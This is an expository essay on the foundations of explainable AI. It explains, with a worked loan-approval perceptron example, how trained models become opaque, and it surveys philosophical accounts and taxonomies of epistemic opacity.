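# Foundational questions for explainable AI: opacity, the people it affects, explanation and its limits

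## How a trained model becomes hard to explain

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people, including the engineers who build them, the staff who use them, the officials who inspect them and the members of the public whose loans or medical treatment depend on them. The field exists because many of these systems give accurate answers that nobody, including their developers, can explain.

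Most older AI programs did not raise the problem in this form. MYCIN, a research prototype from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, used rules written by hand and could list the ones that had contributed to a diagnosis. In machine learning, people supply examples instead of rules, and a program works out from the examples how to turn inputs into outputs.

### What training does

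A trained *model* is a function that takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as a risk score. Its *parameters*, numbers set during training, determine which output each input produces. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, the parameters are mainly weights on the connections between simple units. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds up the results, transforms the total and passes it to the next layer of units.

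*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how the weights get their values. Researchers first fix the architecture, meaning how many units there are, how they connect and how each one transforms its total. Every setting of the weights then gives a different function, and training is a search among those functions. The search needs examples with known answers and a *loss function*, which turns the gap between the model's answer and the known answer into a number. One common loss function squares the gap, so an output of 0.7 when the right answer is 1 gives a loss of 0.3², or 0.09.

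The usual search method is gradient descent. The program works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss, nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Researchers then test the model on examples kept out of training. If it does badly, they change the set-up and train again.

Developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, as Zednik (2019) notes in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, but they typically leave the parameter values, which determine what the model does, to training. This makes the method attractive, because training can find subtle solutions that no programmer would have thought of. It also means that no programmer had the solution in mind, so there is nobody to ask about it.

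### A loan rule, written and trained

A lender records three facts about each applicant, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the applicant has sufficient income (I), has no outstanding debt (D) and has lived at one address for a long time (R). The lender approves when I is 1 and at least one of D and R is 1, or I ∧ (D ∨ R) in logical notation. One applicant has sufficient income but also has a debt and has lived at the present address for only a short time (I = 1, D = 0, R = 0), so the lender refuses.

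Now suppose that the lender never writes this rule down and has a program learn it from decided cases. The smallest network that can do the job has a single unit. It multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and approves when the sum exceeds a threshold. The weights and the threshold all start at zero, and the program goes through the eight possible applicants again and again. After a wrong refusal it adds 1 to the weight of every fact that holds for the applicant and lowers the threshold by 1; after a wrong approval it does the reverse. (This is the perceptron rule, a much simpler relative of the training that large networks undergo.)

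If the program goes through the applicants in the table below from bottom to top, it makes no mistakes from the eleventh pass on, and the model then approves when 3I + D + R is greater than 3. If it goes from top to bottom, it needs one more pass and ends with a different model, which approves when 3I + 2D + 2R is greater than 4.

| I | D | R | Decision | 3I + D + R (approve above 3) | 3I + 2D + 2R (approve above 4) |
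|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | 0 | 0 |

Nobody chose these numbers, and even the order of the examples affects them. Each one also means very little on its own. The weight on D is 1 in one model and 2 in the other, but debt has the same effect on the decision in both because both compute the lender's rule.

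With only eight cases to check, anyone can recover the rule from either formula by hand. With thirty yes/no facts there would be more than a billion cases. The lender may print its rule on the application form, or it may use a trained network, far larger than this one, that computes the same function. The refusal is the same either way, but the applicant and the clerk who has to deliver the news can find out less about it when the lender uses the network.

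### Why seeing every parameter is not enough

The owner of a network can read every weight and trace the arithmetic, but the parameters work jointly. Even in the loan rule, long residence changes the decision only for applicants who have sufficient income and also have a debt, so no single figure captures "the effect of residence". Such dependence occurs throughout a network with many layers. Because parameters interact in this non-additive way, Zednik judges it almost impossible to understand or predict how a particular input becomes a particular output, even for someone who knows the individual values.

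Size makes a trained model even harder to explain. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a preprint on the politics of AI governance, the leading language models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, and even full access to them may not reveal what led to a specific output.

The parameters may also be the wrong thing to look at, even if the list of them is complete and accurate. Many networks form internal patterns that represent abstract properties of the data, and these patterns do not correspond to individual weights. Zednik argues that knowing these patterns is often more useful for explaining behaviour than knowing the weights.

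Watching the training doesn't help much either. Stein and Raidl observe that a network's designers have full access to the learning process and still work hard to explain what happens in it. One of their examples is "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Companies add a real obstacle when they keep models secret, but publishing the weights would remove only that obstacle.

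### The main families of explanation

One broad response is to avoid the problem by using an *interpretable model*, which is simple enough for people to follow directly, like the written version of the lender's rule. The other is to train whatever model works best and analyse it afterwards, which yields a *post hoc explanation*. Either way, the explanation may concern one output (why did the lender refuse this applicant?) or the whole model (what generally raises an applicant's chances?).

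*Feature attribution* is one of several families of post hoc methods. It gives each input feature a number for its share in one output, measured against a comparison case called the reference input. Suppose the reference input is an applicant for whom all three facts hold. The refused applicant differs from this one only in D and R, so an attribution might divide the refusal between those two and assign nothing to income. For images, an attribution is usually a heatmap that highlights the pixels with the largest shares.

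A *counterfactual explanation* states which change to the input would have changed the output. The refused applicant has two short ones: the lender would have approved the application either without the debt or with long residence.

A *surrogate model* is a simpler model built to imitate a complex one, either as a whole or only in its behaviour near one input. In the loan case, the surrogate "approve whenever income is sufficient" agrees with the lender on seven of the eight possible applicants, but it is wrong about the applicant who asked for an explanation. This is a failure of *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes.

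Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are very large neural networks that developers first train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous quantities of text. A model produces an answer by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Many of these models write out their reasoning before the answer, in text called the *chain of thought*. The model generates this text token by token too, and the text feeds into the answer that follows. The chain of thought is not guaranteed to report the computation behind the answer, even though it looks like an explanation. *Mechanistic interpretability* instead tries to explain a network by finding the internal parts and interactions that produce its behaviour.

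### Four questions, and where they came from

All these methods produce something, but it is harder to say when one has succeeded. The refused applicant could receive an attribution, a counterfactual, a surrogate rule and a file of weights, and might reasonably ask which is the explanation. The answer depends on four prior questions. What is the opacity that explanations are supposed to remove? Whom does it affect, given that the clerk and the applicant may need to know different things? What distinguishes an explanation from a description or a reassuring story? And what can no explanation provide, however good the methods become?

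Philosophers of science worked on a version of the first question before it had much to do with AI. Scientists began using computer simulations in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). A simulation typically works through a mathematical model step by step, often because nobody can solve the equations on paper, and the steps are too many and too fast for anyone to check. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called this "epistemic opacity". Roughly, a process is opaque to a person who does not know everything relevant to how it reached its result.

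Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss claimed that simulation raised few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys (2009) replied in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* that these techniques "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Philosophers had treated knowledge as something that people acquire and check, but scientists now relied on results that no person or group could reproduce by hand. Humphreys placed the turning point in the mid-1940s, when physicists first used electronic computers to run Monte Carlo methods, which calculate with random numbers.

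A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) credits Humphreys with seeing, about thirty years ago, that the debates over Monte Carlo simulation might bear on the neural networks that AI researchers were then developing. On this view, a network's being inscrutable need not be an objection to using it, since physicists already used simulations that were inscrutable in practice. Networks are a harder case, though, because nobody wrote the function that a trained network computes, whereas whoever wrote the equations behind a typical physics simulation can say what they are meant to represent.

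In scientific use, this leaves both the phenomenon and the model's own working unexplained, and the two are easily confused. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Minds and Machines Special Issue*, illustrate them with AlphaFold2, a network from Google's DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Researchers had struggled with this problem for decades, and the network's predictions came close to the shapes measured in experiments. Yet the network does not explain how proteins fold, and how it makes its predictions also needs explaining. XAI is mainly concerned with the second question. The special issue that the three edited followed a workshop within a research project on simulation and machine learning at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, so the project brought together the older debate about simulation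 and the newer one about machine learning.

Zednik applied Humphreys's notion of opacity to XAI. He complained that the field had plenty of techniques but no agreed standard for judging whether a technique had explained anything, and he called for a "normative framework" to supply one. He listed several open questions, including what different people require of an explanation, how explaining relates to describing, predicting and understanding, and what the prospects are as systems grow more powerful. His list overlaps heavily with the four questions.

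The Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour (AISB) then hosted a symposium on overcoming opacity in machine learning. The call, posted as PhilEvents' *Overcoming Opacity in Machine Learning @ AISB 2020*, described the two responses as attempts to solve the "black box problem" by post hoc analysis or to evade it with interpretable systems, and asked whether either could work. The papers appeared in the proceedings of AISB's online convention in April 2021 (AISB, 2021). Their subjects included the technical barriers to adopting post hoc methods and the claim that there is no explanation without inference.

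*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) finds that the literature still has not sufficiently explained why opacity is a problem, when it is one, and for whom. It traces the worry about opacity to the human practice of explaining and justifying decisions.

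## What it means for a system to be opaque

Most philosophical work on opaque AI starts from a two-sentence definition of epistemic opacity that Humphreys wrote in 2009 about computer simulation. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, calls it the most frequently cited definition in a field that has never agreed on one. Most disputes about it concern single words, such as "all", "know" and "impossible".

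### Two definitions

In Humphreys's basic sense, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t when X does not know at t every epistemically relevant element of it. ("Epistemic" means concerned with knowledge.)

Opacity is relative to an agent, so nothing is opaque in itself. The lender's procedure can be opaque to the applicant and clear to the clerk. The time matters because people learn. If the clerk explains the rule, the procedure may stop being opaque to the applicant. The word "process" matters too, because Humphreys had in mind a simulation while it runs, and he thought it a category mistake to treat a file of code as a simulation. In the loan case, the process is whatever turns one application into one refusal. Since X has to know every relevant element, a single gap in X's knowledge is enough to make the process opaque to X. Humphreys left readers to define partial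 and full opacity if they wanted to.

Humphreys's stronger notion is essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. He thought that most processes in computational science were essentially opaque to humans. A team can sometimes check a long proof that no member could check alone, but dividing the work among more people doesn't help with a simulation.

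### What makes an element relevant

Humphreys said only that this depends on the kind of process. He gave the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a particular step to accept the theorem and another finds the same step too trivial to mention.

Zednik fills the gap by defining relevance in terms of explanation. He treats an element as something like a step in turning inputs into outputs, and it is relevant when the agent can cite it to explain another element or the final output. He deliberately leaves "explain" broad. Someone might explain an output by the magnetic state of the hardware, by the mathematics, or by the goal that some internal quantity represents. He considers all of these legitimate, though not equally useful to everyone. An engineer repairing the lender's network may want to cite weights or internal patterns, while the applicant wants to cite her debt and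 her short residence. The relevant elements therefore differ for the engineer and the applicant, and so does what each must learn before the system is transparent to them.

He describes a relevant element as one that the agent already knows and can cite. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody ever fails to know a relevant element, so no system would be opaque to anyone. He must mean an element that the agent could cite if she knew it, since he goes on to say that an agent reaches transparency by seeking knowledge of the relevant elements.

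Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, raises a more serious worry. If relevance depends on what an agent wants to know, a process stops being opaque to anyone who doesn't care how it works. The lender's network would then be transparent to a rejected applicant who didn't care why she was refused. Zednik partly answers this by tying the relevant elements to what people need to know for their roles, which they still have if they lose interest. Sullivan adds, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, that a researcher needs more transparency when the risk of error is more serious, even if the researcher's interests stay the same.

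### Four cases

Suppose first that the lender prints its rule, I ∧ (D ∨ R), on the application form and a clerk applies it by hand. The process is not opaque to a refused applicant, because she knows the rule and her own three facts and can cite her debt and short residence to explain the refusal. She may still wonder why the lender cares about residence, but that question concerns how the lender chose the rule, which is a different process.

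Suppose the lender now keeps the same rule secret. The process becomes opaque to the applicant, though not to the clerk, who has the manual. It isn't essentially opaque to the applicant, because the clerk could explain the rule in one sentence. But under the basic definition, she is in the same position as someone facing a network with a billion weights. The definition leaves out why a person lacks the knowledge, which is one reason later writers have sorted opacity by its causes.

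In the third case, the lender uses a network and publishes every weight. With the one-unit network from the loan example, anyone can then recover the rule. With a billion weights, publication gives people access to the weights but not knowledge of them. Reading one per second would take more than thirty years. The weights would also be the wrong elements for the applicant, who could not cite any of them to explain why the lender refused her.

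The last case is an expert who somehow knows every weight and still cannot predict what the network will do. Whether the network is opaque to her depends on whether opacity is defined for a process or for a system. The steps of the process are the products and sums computed from the weights for a particular loan application. She doesn't know these until someone works them out, so the process is opaque to her. But Zednik quotes the definition with "system" in place of "process". If the relevant elements of the system are its weights, she knows them all and the network is transparent to her, which is hard to accept when she can't say whether the next applicant will get a loan. Zednik avoids this conclusion because he also counts the network's internal patterns as elements, and she doesn't know those.

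### How much is "all"?

If a system is opaque to anyone who doesn't know all its elements, nearly everything may be opaque, since hardly anyone knows all the elements of anything. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schliesser, uses "Humphreys opacity" to mean the inability to follow the steps from an input to a desired output in time for the person responsible. In a comment on the post in June 2026, a reader asked whether cars, refrigerators and pasteurised milk were opaque too, since he didn't know how any of them worked. Schliesser replied that it depends on the circumstances, because opacity is relative to the responsible agent. Another reader thought that what matters is whether the relevant experts can trace a failure back to its cause, not whether laypeople understand the system.

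Refrigerators are fairly transparent by that second test, but language models are not if Schliesser is right. He claims that investigators can often see how a model's output contributed to an accident but not which instructions or internal states produced the output. Beisbart makes a similar revision, suggesting that philosophers who call simulations opaque without saying to whom mean opaque to a scientist of average ability.

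A defender of the definition can also reply that X need only know the *relevant* elements. Beisbart thinks this leads to a dilemma over how finely to divide a process. One can divide a climate simulation into a few large computations, each giving the state of the climate at one moment. Those seem relevant, but there are few of them and a scientist can read their results in the output, so the simulation isn't opaque by the definition. Or one can divide it into single additions. Nobody can know all of those, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant, and if they aren't, the simulation again isn't opaque.

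One way out, which Beisbart credits to Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, is to call a computation opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. The idea comes from a debate about the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, which required a machine to check more than a thousand configurations. A person cannot check the whole of such a computation however it is divided, so this definition avoids the dilemma. Beisbart objects that it only renames a familiar problem. Simulation scientists have long known that they cannot verify their programs by hand, so they test them on problems with known answers.

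San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (2020) instead treats opacity as a matter of degree, which answers the complaint about "all" fairly well. An applicant may know that the debt counted against her but not that long residence would have made up for it. She is better off than an applicant who knows neither, but under the yes-or-no definition the system is opaque to both.

### Knowing every step without understanding

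Beisbart's main objection is that a person could know all the elements of a process and still find it opaque. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of the computations in a simulation and has checked each one. She knows that a variable rose above 1 at some step and what values all the variables had one step earlier. But she may not know which of those earlier values made the variable rise above 1, or what would have happened if one of them had been different. Beisbart concludes that she has knowledge but lacks understanding.

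In the one-unit loan network, following the steps is almost enough to understand the decision. Someone who works through the formula for the refused application gets 3 + 0 + 0 = 3, which is not greater than 3. She can easily see that clearing the debt would have raised the total to 4. In a large network, the same record of steps would be millions of lines long, and she would have to run the network again to find out what clearing the debt would do.

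A defender of Humphreys could reply that the connections between steps are also relevant elements, so Susan doesn't know every relevant element. I think this reply is partly right, since "debt matters only when income is sufficient and residence is short" is a fact that a person can know. But for a network with many inputs, a complete list of such facts could be enormous, and Susan could have the entire list and still be slow to answer a new question from it. Understanding seems to require a more compact grasp of how the output depends on the input. Whether that grasp may be approximate is a separate dispute.

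Beisbart illustrates the point with HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, which in one application predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. He distinguishes three ways to explain such a result: by the physics of the computer's hardware, by the computations, or by the starting state of the modelled ocean and atmosphere and the equations that govern them. No one can give the first two explanations. The third is not too difficult, because a scientist can know the starting state and the equations, and can have good evidence that the program solves them accurately enough.

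Understanding why the simulation produced this figure is much harder. The scientist would have to infer how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, for example, or which changes would have brought it down to 0.32 metres. She could make a change and run the simulation again, as climate scientists do, but one run may cover 400 years in about seven million half-hour steps, and the computing time may not be available. People who have worked with many runs get better at judging the effect of a change, though mostly its direction and less its size.

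Beisbart therefore replaces the definition. On his account, a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its typical applications turn out as they do. These scientists have set the method up and just used it for the first time. Defining opacity by difficulty works better than defining it by lack of knowledge. If a lender prints its rule on the back of a form and an applicant never turns the form over, the applicant doesn't know the rule, but it would be odd to blame that on the opacity of the lender's procedure. Difficulty also comes in degrees, and people can overcome it.

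### Impossible, or only too expensive

Whether a system is essentially opaque depends heavily on time and money, even though the term suggests a permanent barrier. On Zednik's reading, what an agent can know depends on her limited time, funds and computing power, so a method that uses these more efficiently can reduce what is impossible for her to know. Greif takes "the nature of X" to mean the limits on how much information, and of what kind and complexity, an agent can process. On that reading, opacity is essential only to the extent that the agent has no realistic way around those limits.

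Humphreys probably would not have objected to this. He thought philosophers of science relied too much on what is possible "in principle", and he called it a fantasy to reason about a future computer that calculates everything in no time. A weather simulation that runs more slowly than the weather itself cannot predict it. He also wrote that if mathematicians found a formula that solved a simulation's equations directly, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. The millions of old steps would no longer be relevant, even though nobody had learned them, much as the weights of the loan network stop mattering to someone who has worked out the rule.

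This means that whether a system is "essentially opaque" can change over time, since the term means roughly "beyond people like us with the tools we have". A more permanent notion needs a separate definition. Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, provide one by distinguishing fundamental opacity from contingent kinds, and ask whether physicists can overcome the contingent ones.

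### What it takes to "know" an algorithm

The discussion so far relies on the word "know", which Humphreys did not define. Beisbart lists several things it could mean. X might have to know that an element exists, what function it has, what goes in and comes out, or whether its result is correct.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022) use logic to define opacity in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a justified belief can be true by luck. A clerk who learns the lender's rule from an out-of-date manual that happens to match the current one is in roughly this position. Kubyshkina and Petrolo therefore base their definition on justification. An algorithm is opaque to an agent at a given time if she lacks a justification for at least one of its input, its procedure and its output.

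Their example is a face-recognition network. A user may not know which images the developers trained it on (input). She may not know what the operations in its inner layers do (procedure). Or she may know that two photographs show the same person when the network's output is that they don't (output). In symbols, an algorithm is opaque when

¬K(input) ∨ ¬□(procedure) ∨ ¬B(output).

K, □ and B stand for knowing, having evidence and believing, and all three are defined over the situations the agent considers possible. She knows something if it holds in all of them. She has evidence for it if it holds throughout at least one of her bodies of evidence. She believes it if it holds in every situation that remains once she has combined as much mutually consistent evidence as she can.

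The two authors and a colleague later judged this version too idealised, partly because it did not represent the inside of an AI system. Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2023), in *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity*, use a richer logic that can describe individual inputs and their features. They imagine a classifier that recognises dogs by the shape of the head, the shape of the nose and the length of the whiskers. A user gives it a photograph of a cat whose head, but nothing else, matches a dog's. The classifier is transparent to her if she meets three conditions:

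- she doesn't rule out that the photograph has this combination of features
- for every possible input, she has evidence of a process that evaluates it
- she doesn't disbelieve the result

The middle condition is demanding. A user doesn't meet it if they have evidence about how the classifier treats the cat but none about how it would treat a wolf. Because the condition covers inputs other than the one at hand, it requires something close to what Susan lacked.

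The other two conditions seem too weak to count as justification. Someone with no idea what the classifier does can meet both, because she has no grounds for ruling anything out. The output condition can also fail for the wrong reason. Suppose an applicant has read the lender's printed rule but misremembers how long she has lived at her address, and so is convinced that the rule entitles her to a loan. She disbelieves the refusal, so the lender's procedure counts as opaque to her, but I would say she is just mistaken about how long she has lived there. The logic makes the vague word precise, but the choice of conditions still needs a defence from outside the logic.

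### Symptoms and causes

*In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart 2026) starts with complaints about the opacity of machine learning, which Beisbart collected from working scientists and commentators. The complaints all describe scientists struggling to achieve something with these models, such as predicting their outputs accurately. He treats these struggles as symptoms and asks whether opacity in Humphreys's sense is the right diagnosis.

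He answers that it applies to some forms of machine learning and is a partial cause of the trouble. (It wouldn't apply to the one-unit loan network, because anyone can know every step.) One of the other causes is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models.

That finding fits his earlier work on simulation well. The climate scientist could explain the 0.44 metres because she had a description in terms of oceans and atmosphere and could ignore the individual computations. A trained network comes with no such description, so people lack this manageable way of explaining its output, even if they learn every step of its computation.

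Beisbart sees two ways to clarify the word "opacity". It could be an umbrella term for all the difficulties people have with these models, or it could name one specific problem that largely explains those difficulties.

The umbrella sense of "opaque" fits how people talk, and Beisbart had earlier argued for staying close to ordinary usage because writers slide back into it anyway. He cites Cyrille Imbert, who lists Humphreys's kind of opacity and adds another that arises when experts from different fields run a simulation together and none of them understands the whole. This second kind doesn't come from the number of steps. But a listener who hears "this model is opaque" in the umbrella sense learns only that somebody finds something about it difficult, not what would help. For example, developers who test a model on thousands of cases can get better at predicting it but may be no closer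 to explaining a single output.

For explainable AI, the specific use of "opacity" seems better to me, provided the problem it names isn't just the number of steps. A more useful candidate is that a person lacks the knowledge needed to explain what the system does, including higher-level patterns and how the output depends on the input. Difficulty in predicting or correcting a model is then a possible effect of opacity, which researchers can test for. If they give engineers the missing knowledge and the engineers still can't predict the model, something else was also making it hard to predict.

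## Different kinds of opacity and their remedies

An applicant may be unable to explain a loan refusal because the lender keeps its rule secret, because she can't read the notation it's written in, or because nobody has worked out what the lender's network does. Publishing the rule would help only with the first problem. Philosophers and social scientists have therefore divided opacity into kinds. Several such lists now exist, and most of them classify different things, so they conflict less than they seem to.

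### Sorting by cause

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep a system secret. People may lack the technical skill to understand a system they can inspect. Or the learned model's form and scale may make it hard to understand, since training optimises a function over a huge number of dimensions and people don't reason that way.

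Each source of opacity can occur alone. The lender's secret rule is opaque only because it is secret, and the published network with a billion weights is opaque to a skilled engineer only because of its form and scale. If the lender prints "I ∧ (D ∨ R)" on the application form, an applicant who has never seen logical notation still can't use it, but a minute of teaching would fix that.

Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, extend the list to eight sources. They divide the obstacles in the system itself into complexity and "foreign representation". A network may store a familiar concept such as "tree" in an unfamiliar form, spread over many units. Researchers can then try to map that form onto the concept. A network may also respond to a pattern that means nothing to people, in which case Mann, Crook and colleagues suggest inventing a new concept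 for it, or settling for an approximation if no concept will do.

They add missing tools and a lack of resources, such as computing time, to missing skills as sources of opacity. The other sources are social: intentional concealment, dependence on colleagues whose work one cannot assess, and lost knowledge. COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s, still runs a great deal of business software while the last generation of its programmers retires. Such a program can be opaque to the company that owns it, even without secrecy or machine learning. The company can reverse engineer or replace it, though good documentation would have been cheaper.

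Mann and colleagues also suggest an order of diagnosis. The investigator first asks whether someone is concealing the system, then whether the relevant experts find it opaque. If the experts don't, the cause is probably something that laypeople lack. If they do, the possible causes are complexity, foreign representation and dependence on others. This order is sensible, but an investigator who finds concealment should still check for other causes. The taxonomy allows one system to have several sources of opacity at once, and a company may not understand the system it is hiding.

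### The algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel asks what skilled people can know about a system they are free to inspect, leaving aside opacity that comes from secrecy or lack of skill. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that take it from input to output. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

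The loan networks show that a person can have functional transparency without structural transparency. Someone may know that a network computes the lender's rule without knowing whether its weights are 3, 1 and 1 or 3, 2 and 2. The reverse is often true of a large network, where an engineer can trace the arithmetic through every unit but cannot state any rule that the network computes.

Creel describes a real case in which the algorithm was known but the code was faulty. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model on two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that the field had not known about.

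A run can go wrong even when both the algorithm and the code are fine. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, and nobody could find this out by reading the program. Similarly, a loan applicant can be refused because a clerk typed in a debt she doesn't have. Publishing the rule and the code would not explain the refusal, so somebody has to look at her record.

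### How a network learns and what it has learned

Opacity raises a further worry for scientists who use a network to study the world. In 2022 Boge distinguished two dimensions of opacity in deep networks, which are networks with many layers. *H-opacity* ("how") concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, including the complexity of the computation. *W-opacity* ("what") concerns what the network has learned, that is, which features of the data account for its success.

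To show that the two are independent, Boge proposes the criterion that researchers must be able to address each with variables that do not refer to the other. Two studies serve as evidence.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) measured how much information each layer of a network held about the input and the desired output during training. The layers first gained information about the output, then lost information about the input. Later work found that this result depends heavily on which nonlinear function the units use. Because the inputs were dots on a sphere that could have represented almost anything, the study provided evidence about how networks learn but not about what they find in real data.

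Chang and colleagues (2018) found out what a network relied on without examining its weights. They trained it to pick out a hypothetical new particle in simulated collisions, then reweighted the data so that one physical quantity no longer carried any information, and measured how far performance fell. In one version of the physics, the network could no longer pick out the particle once they removed the information about its mass. In another, the network still did somewhat better than guesswork until they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles emerge.

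These studies show that researchers can make progress on one dimension while ignoring the other. They don't show the much stronger claim that someone who fully understood how a network works could still not know what it has learned. But nobody fully understands how a large network works, so the weaker result is the one that matters in practice.

It also matters that the physicists had a list of quantities to try removing. Boge expects trouble when scientists use a network to group unlabelled data in a field where they don't yet have the right concepts. The network might pick up a real and important pattern, and nobody would know what to test for.

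*Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, Gim's paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies Boge's distinction to XAI. Gim argues that many existing methods mainly make the computation visible and leave the structure the network has learned largely unresolved. If so, a person who trusts a network because of such an explanation may have too little reason to. Gim holds that strong trust based on explanation requires access to the learned structures that produce the output, and that reliable prediction alone doesn't provide that access.

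The charge seems fair for a heatmap that highlights part of an image and leaves the viewer to guess what the network detected there. It is less fair when the viewer knows the subject well. Boge describes researchers who applied feature attribution to a network that predicts distances between the amino acids in a protein. For pairs in direct contact, the highest attributions fell within or between the local folded structures the pair belonged to, which suggested that the network was using information about those structures. The researchers could infer something about what the network had learned because they already had the concept of such a structure.

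The physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They use "interpretability" for the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings and "explainability" for the ability to map the model onto knowledge of physics.

### Which property of a network is to blame

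People commonly blame opacity on the size of networks, their nonlinearity, or the fact that their parameters don't stand for anything. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) tests whether five such proposed causes account for two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* when experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* when they cannot say how in general its training data led to its parameters.

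The test is to take a small model that people find transparent, add one property, and see whether the model becomes opaque. One such model is a decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules. Another is a naive Bayes classifier, which combines probabilities that someone could work out separately by counting cases in the data.

| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? | Case |
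|---|---|---|---|
| Size (very many parameters) | yes | no | a naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters |
| Continuity (values on a continuous scale) | no | no | a small naive Bayes classifier |
| Nonlinearity (effects that don't simply add up) | no | no | a small decision tree |
| Instrumental parameters (no assigned meaning) | no | no | a small tree that uses a compound variable, such as mass computed from volume and density |
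| Incremental training (updates from one batch of examples after another) | no | yes, unless every order gives the same model | a network with two parameters |

Size and incremental training therefore cause different problems. Suppose a naive Bayes classifier sorts film reviews into good and bad by their words. Anyone can work out each parameter by counting how often a word occurs in good and bad reviews, and the order of the reviews doesn't matter, so the training stays transparent at any size. But when a long review contains hundreds of words, some of them evidence for "good" and others for "bad", nobody can keep the reasons for its classification in mind.

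The one-unit loan network has the opposite problem, because its outputs are easy to explain but its weights are not. Someone who has the eight example applicants and the finished weights 3, 1 and 1 cannot say why the weights aren't 3, 2 and 2, because that depended on the order in which the program processed the applicants. A record of that order would be enough to explain the difference. A large network, however, goes through an enormous number of updates, and Søgaard compares asking how it reached its final state to asking how a person came to be who they are.

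Analysis can recover a little of this history. Li et al. (2026) follow an image classifier through saved stages of its training and relate its confidence to the visual prototypes it recognises at each stage. For handwritten digits, their analysis shows how the network comes to tell one digit from another. It doesn't show which training examples determined which weights, so much of what Søgaard means by training-opacity remains.

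Size alone may not be sufficient for opacity. A network with a billion weights might compute nothing more than the lender's rule, and a short description would then make it transparent. Søgaard grants that some problems have such compact solutions and others don't. Lacking a short adequate description is therefore probably sufficient for opacity, and the number of parameters is a rough guide to how long the description must be.

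The test also adds one property at a time to a *small* model, so it can't show what nonlinearity does to a large one. Even in a linear model with a million inputs, a reader can tell from a single weight how changing one input would change the score, which isn't possible in a large nonlinear network. For a similar reason, the philosopher John Zerilli holds that linear models can be inspected piece by piece however big they get. Søgaard replies that networks are no less open to inspection than decision trees, since they can generally be translated into them. But the translated tree may be gigantic, and the reply doesn't remove the linear model's advantage. Nonlinearity can therefore make a large model harder to explain even if it never makes a small one opaque.

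In the paper's abstract, Søgaard traces each kind of opacity to only one of the five properties. In the body, Søgaard concedes that there is no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity, since a proof would require examining every possible source.

### What experts cannot find out

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, sorts opacity by who doesn't know how a system reached its output and whether they could find out. Under *shallow opacity*, the people the system affects don't know, but the institution that runs it could find out. Under *standard opacity*, the experts don't know either, as when a network's own programmers cannot explain how it works. Under *deep opacity*, the experts could not know even with perfect expertise and their best efforts.

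A secret scorecard is a case of shallow opacity without standard opacity. Müller's case of deep opacity comes from privacy. Suppose a hospital publishes a table of patients' ages, nationalities and diagnoses with the names removed. Its analysts know exactly how they made the table, so there is no standard opacity. But they can't know whether somebody will later combine it with another dataset and identify the one patient with a rare nationality. Patients also can't give properly informed consent to a use whose implications nobody can foresee.

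Deep opacity concerns what anyone might ever extract from some data, whereas standard opacity concerns how an existing system works. Deep opacity is therefore not a more severe form of the standard opacity found in neural networks. A spreadsheet can be deeply opaque even when how it works is clear.

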